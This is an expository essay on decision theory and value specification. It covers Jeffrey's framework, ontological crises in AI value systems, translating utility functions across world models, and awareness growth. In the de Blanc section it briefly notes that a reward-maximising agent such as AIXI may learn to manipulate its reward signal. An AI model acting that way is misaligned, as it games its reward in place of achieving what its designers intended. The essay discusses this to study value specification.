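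These conditional probabilities also lead to the main objection to the theory. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each act nice or nasty. If you both act nice, you each get 5. If you both act nasty, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose the two of you think so alike that there is a 90 percent chance you will act the same way. "I act nice" then has desirability 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6. But acting nasty earns you more whatever your twin does, and your choice is only evidence of hers and has no effect on it.

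Broome thinks this may be a serious objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but not as a theory of value. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have reason to be pleased, since your twin would probably do the same. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates the framework from the rule for choosing. Someone can keep the algebra of propositions and choose the act with the best causal effects rather than the highest desirability. This seems a good answer, but the rule then needs causal information that desirabilities don't provide.

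Some philosophers also object to assigning probabilities to one's own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Isaac Levi thinks such probabilities make no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

Under austerity, if the agent with the button becomes certain that it will press today, "I wait today" has probability zero and drops out of the ranking, so the agent can no longer compare pressing with waiting. One reply in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* is that many thoughts about what we would have done are really lessons for later choices. Someone who picks the empty room when the other contained $100 may say "I should have chosen the other room", and mean that she should choose differently next time. This reply works for repeated choices, but an agent that presses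 the button today has no later choice to apply the lesson to.

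## What happens to a utility function when the description of the world changes?

The values of Jeffrey's agent depend on which propositions its language can express. A utility function on worlds likewise depends on how the agent describes worlds, and the agent may have to change that description as it learns.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent believes in classical physics, where temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function assigns numbers to arrangements of moving atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic and may not appear in the description at all. The states of the new theory are outside the utility function's domain. Physicists can define temperature in quantum terms, but the old utility function does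 not include their definition, so someone has to add it.

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of its environment. An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own perceptions, as Hutter's AIXI does when it maximises the rewards it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change its environment. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

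### Mapping new states to old ones

Let U be a utility function on the states of an old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that sends each state of the new model to a state of the old one, so that a new state s can have the utility U(φ(s)). If φ instead sends s to a probability distribution over old states, the utility of s is the expected value of U under that distribution.

His models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the action and the previous state determine the probability of each possible next state. The current state then determines the probability of each observation the agent could make. Both models have the same possible actions and observations.

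φ should not depend on how the states are named. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc therefore also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. One can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, making the prediction there, and translating the result back. This should give nearly the same probabilities as predicting directly in the new model, and the same should hold with the two models swapped. A translated state should also produce nearly the same observations as the original.

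He measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model gives the possible results probabilities pᵢ and the translation gives them qᵢ, the divergence is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the probabilities agree, and infinite if the translation assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability in the model. The best φ and ψ minimise its sum over all states and actions.

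In De Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer search from random starting points produced this map as the best of ten attempts:

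| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets utility 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect. The ends have to match because of what the agent observes there. At place 5 the agent is certain to see the right end, so mapping place 5 to old place 3 would give infinite divergence.

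The middle of the corridor translates less well. If the agent steps right from place 3, the new model puts it at place 4 with certainty, but the detour through the old model puts it there with probability only 0.36 and at place 5 with probability 0.50. The old model has too few places for every detour to be accurate. This doesn't harm an agent that wants to be at the right end. But if the agent wanted to be at old place 3, the same map would give utility 1 to new place 4 and about 1/2 to new place 3, and it is less clear that the agent should accept this.

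De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and hopes others will find better ones. The method covers only finite models with fixed sensors and actions, and takes too much computation when the models are large. He also questions his distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. One could instead give the agent a single model with utilities for some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the others.

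De Blanc's criterion can also fail when an agent cares about things it cannot observe. Suppose both models include a distant planet that either has life or doesn't, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on which. A map between the models has no error whether it matches life with life or life with no life. The criterion therefore does not determine which map to use, although the two maps give the agent opposite preferences about the planet.

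### Summing over translations

Kosoy's agent averages over all binary sequences, so its expected utility does not refer to any particular physical theory. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, Kosoy, writing as Squark, asks how such an agent could use a theory T it has discovered. T must include laws as well as probabilities for initial conditions. In a grid universe, for example, a coin toss could determine whether each cell starts full.

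The obvious approximation to expected utility, C + E_T(U(x)), fails because the theory T describes histories in the encoding natural to the theory, whereas the utility function U is defined on the encoding natural to the agent's values. E_T averages over the histories x that T allows, and the constant C stands for universes where T is false. Suppose 1 means a full cell of the Game of Life in T's encoding, but 0 means full in U's. A nearly empty grid with one glider is then evaluated as a nearly full grid that breaks the game's rules almost everywhere. U is about equally low whether or not the agent makes a glider, so the agent has almost no reason to make one.

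Squark's solution is to add up the results of many translations:

C + Σ 2^−|f| · E_T(U(f(x))).

The sum runs over a chosen set of programs f that take little computation, including one that leaves x unchanged, and |f| is the length of f in bits. In the example, one of these programs swaps 0s and 1s. If it is five bits long and a glider is worth 9, creating a glider raises its term in the sum by 9/32. The term for the unchanged history may be much larger in magnitude, but it is about the same whatever the agent does, so the swapping program's term determines whether the agent creates a glider.

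The derivation of this formula relies on several approximations that Squark does not prove:

- The agent considers only universes in which it has made the observations that led it to T, and treats the contribution of universes where T is false as a constant.
- The Solomonoff prior is roughly a sum of the translation programs applied to a core of hypotheses that are not themselves translations of other hypotheses.
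- The agent can only estimate expected utilities, and its estimate of a sum is close to the sum of its estimates if the programs are cheap enough to run.
- If the set of programs is also large enough, the theory's average can replace the average over the core hypotheses.

Squark calls the last step only "plausible" and gives no bound on the error. The last two conditions also conflict somewhat, because a larger set of programs increases the computation needed for the whole sum.

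De Blanc chooses the map that lets two models predict each other best, whereas Squark's formula uses every translation that takes little computation and gives shorter ones more weight. The formula can break the tie about life on the distant planet because one of the two translations may be shorter. But which one is shorter depends on the encodings and the choice of machine, so the agent's preference about the planet also depends on them.

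### Computations as a common domain

In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own way. Utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, and is not assigned to the physical states themselves. The theory uses each hypothesis to derive which computations are running. An agent that starts describing the world with quantum fields instead of atoms has to work out again which computations are running, but its utility function keeps the same domain.

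Kosoy treats facts about computations as the right domain, so an agent that cares about something else, such as temperature, must translate that concern into facts about computations. Kosoy does not claim that the physical states solve the translation problem.

The theory imposes a condition called the monotonicity principle. If the outputs of all programs stay the same, running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, and each corresponds to a program. The principle requires

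U(neither) ≤ U(red only) ≤ U(both), and U(neither) ≤ U(green only) ≤ U(both).

The agent may prefer red to green, but it cannot dislike green so much that red alone would be better than having both. More generally, the destruction of the universe must be the worst possible outcome, and creating another universe with no causal connection to ours can never be bad, whatever happens there. A selfish agent cannot consider anything worse than its own death.

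Monotonicity rules out ordinary preferences about pain. Many people think, for example, that endless torment would be worse than death, or that a universe full of misery would be worse than none. Kosoy regards this conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. About a year after publishing it, she wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. The conflict seems a more serious drawback than that of her earlier condition, upper semicontinuity, which rules out some preferences about endless histories.

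### Values inside a person's model

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but no one observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't make it noticeable. The person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would prefer the one without the genocide. Their preference is therefore about what is really happening, not about the pictures or their judgement of them.

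On this view, the natural domain of a person's utility function is the set of ways to assign values to the variables in their model. To apply the function to physical worlds, we need a map from worlds to those variables, and an exact map may not exist. This fits Demski's view that an agent can value propositions about tables as directly as propositions about quarks.

Chemists in the eighteenth century thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed room goes out when the air can hold no more of it. Suppose one of these chemists wants to keep phlogiston out of the air in a sickroom. There is no phlogiston, but a burning candle uses up oxygen and produces carbon dioxide, so "little phlogiston" could be translated as either "plenty of oxygen" or "little carbon dioxide". When a candle burns in a closed room, oxygen falls as carbon dioxide rises,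 so both translations rank the air the same way. If someone then releases oxygen from a cylinder without removing the carbon dioxide, the air improves under the first translation but not the second, and the chemist's utility function does not determine which translation to use.

He might remember that he wanted the air to be good for the patient. That may be enough here, but "health" is another variable in his model and also needs a translation. Some variables have no plausible counterpart. If a person wants their ancestors' spirits to be content, but there are no spirits, no physical world satisfies this wish better than another.

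We can accept Wentworth's claim and still use physical worlds as a domain, but the map from worlds to the person's variables then becomes part of the preference. Changing the map changes what we take the person to want. How to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases therefore seems to be partly a question about the person's values, which a better physical theory would not answer by itself.

### When new possibilities appear

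The agent in the corridor discovers a place it had not known about. Economists and philosophers call such discoveries awareness growth. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) build an agent's states from the acts and consequences it knows about. A state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

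Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose four old states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent gives five new ones a total of 0.2. The old probabilities then fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating removes states and scales up the others in proportion. When the agent discovers a new act, the old states are split into parts and no states are added outside them. The probabilities of each old state's parts sum to that state's original probability.

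Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences. The main condition for new consequences is that the agent keeps its earlier ranking of any two acts that have the same consequences in all the new states. These conditions don't determine how probable the new states are. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) notes more generally that, without further constraints, uncountably many probability measures on an enlarged set agree with the old one about the relative probabilities of old events. Karni and Vierø argue that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either.

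### Counterexamples to the ratio rule

The philosopher Richard Bradley extends the rule to propositions in general. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that this version fails. In her example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until then, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" each had probability 1/2. If all old ratios stay the same, these two propositions must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the singer being the other tenant.

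A natural repair is to keep only the ratio between the landlord's probability and Bob's, but it gives the wrong result for a fair coin. Under this repair, the landlord, Bob and the other tenant might get probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Now suppose you think the tails side of a fair coin always shows a lion, then realise that some coins show Stonehenge there. Heads corresponds to the landlord, the lion to Bob and Stonehenge to the other tenant, so the same repair would lower the probability of heads to 0.4. Since the coin is fair, heads should stay at 0.5, while the lion might fall to 0.4 and Stonehenge get 0.1.

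The two cases have the same formal structure but need different answers, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction of the rule will work. She thinks people already have attitudes to possibilities they have not consciously considered. A guest who knows the flat well would be astonished to hear of another tenant, while a first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised. Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that we must separate two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the revised set, and we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

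Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give examples in which a new idea is evidence about an old question. In one, a filmgoer thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the film's language may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's simple-minded owner would choose easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If easy language has probability 0.8, and a thriller has probability 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62.

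Steele and Stefánsson find it artificial to say that her awareness first grows in accordance with the rule and that she then learns something about the film. They object that no new evidence explains the second change of belief. They accept that the rule may be right in Karni and Vierø's more limited setting. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since relaxed the original model so that discovering a consequence can also rule out states that the agent used to think possible.

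Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that an agent slightly unsure of its own probabilities can also break the rule. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident in one probability assignment and 10 percent confident in another, and acts on whichever it trusts most. After a discovery, the first assignment can be extended in many ways. If the agent divides its 90 percent equally among ten extensions, each gets 9 percent, so the agent now acts on a single extension of the second assignment, which has 10 percent. The ratios between the old probabilities then change, even though the agent followed the rule for each assignment. This result depends on the agent choosing a single assignment, since an agent that averaged over all of them would keep the old ratios.

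Steele and Stefánsson model a possibility as an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic proposition the agent is aware of, rather than as a fixed possible world. The agent excludes assignments it considers inconsistent. When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, a new set of possibilities replaces the old one. A utility function on the old set then needs a translation to the new set, just as it does after a change of physical theory.

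### What is a new outcome worth?

Research on awareness growth deals more with beliefs than with values. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, for example, takes an agent's basic ends as given. Karni and Vierø do impose a condition on values, which they call invariant risk preferences. It requires that discoveries not change how the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences, so the new utility function agrees with the old one wherever both apply.

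Suppose the traveller who gives Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1 learns that she could also go to Dublin. The three old numbers stay the same. If she is indifferent between Cardiff and an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, Dublin has utility 2. The old utilities did not determine this number, so she has to form a new preference.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) observes that game theorists who study unawareness implicitly assume that risk preferences do not change with awareness. Schipper says that an experiment he and Ma published in 2017 found no evidence against this assumption, but that it only added outcomes to lotteries and did not test experiences that might transform a person's outlook.

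The assumption is less plausible when a discovery divides an old outcome. The traveller ranked Cardiff above Bangkok, but if it had never occurred to her that her brother might be away from Cardiff, realising this could reverse her ranking of these two old outcomes. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) models how people choose partners and allows for such changes, because a person's preferences in the model depend on which characteristics they are aware of.

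A defender of invariance can reply that the original outcome was really "Cardiff with my brother there", which is still worth 1. This reply preserves invariance, but the traveller could not have described the outcome that way before the discovery. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness growth always consists of drawing finer distinctions. If so, every discovery splits what the agent had treated as one possibility, and may change its value.

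An agent can prepare for some changes in its description of the world. Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent with a degree of belief that it will discover consequences it cannot yet imagine. The agent also assigns a utility to those consequences, even though they may not exist. Someone who expects unknown consequences to be bad can therefore avoid a new technology without being able to say what might go wrong. But because the agent assigns one utility to everything it has not imagined, it cannot rank possible discoveries against one another, and it still has to extend its utility function when it discovers something.
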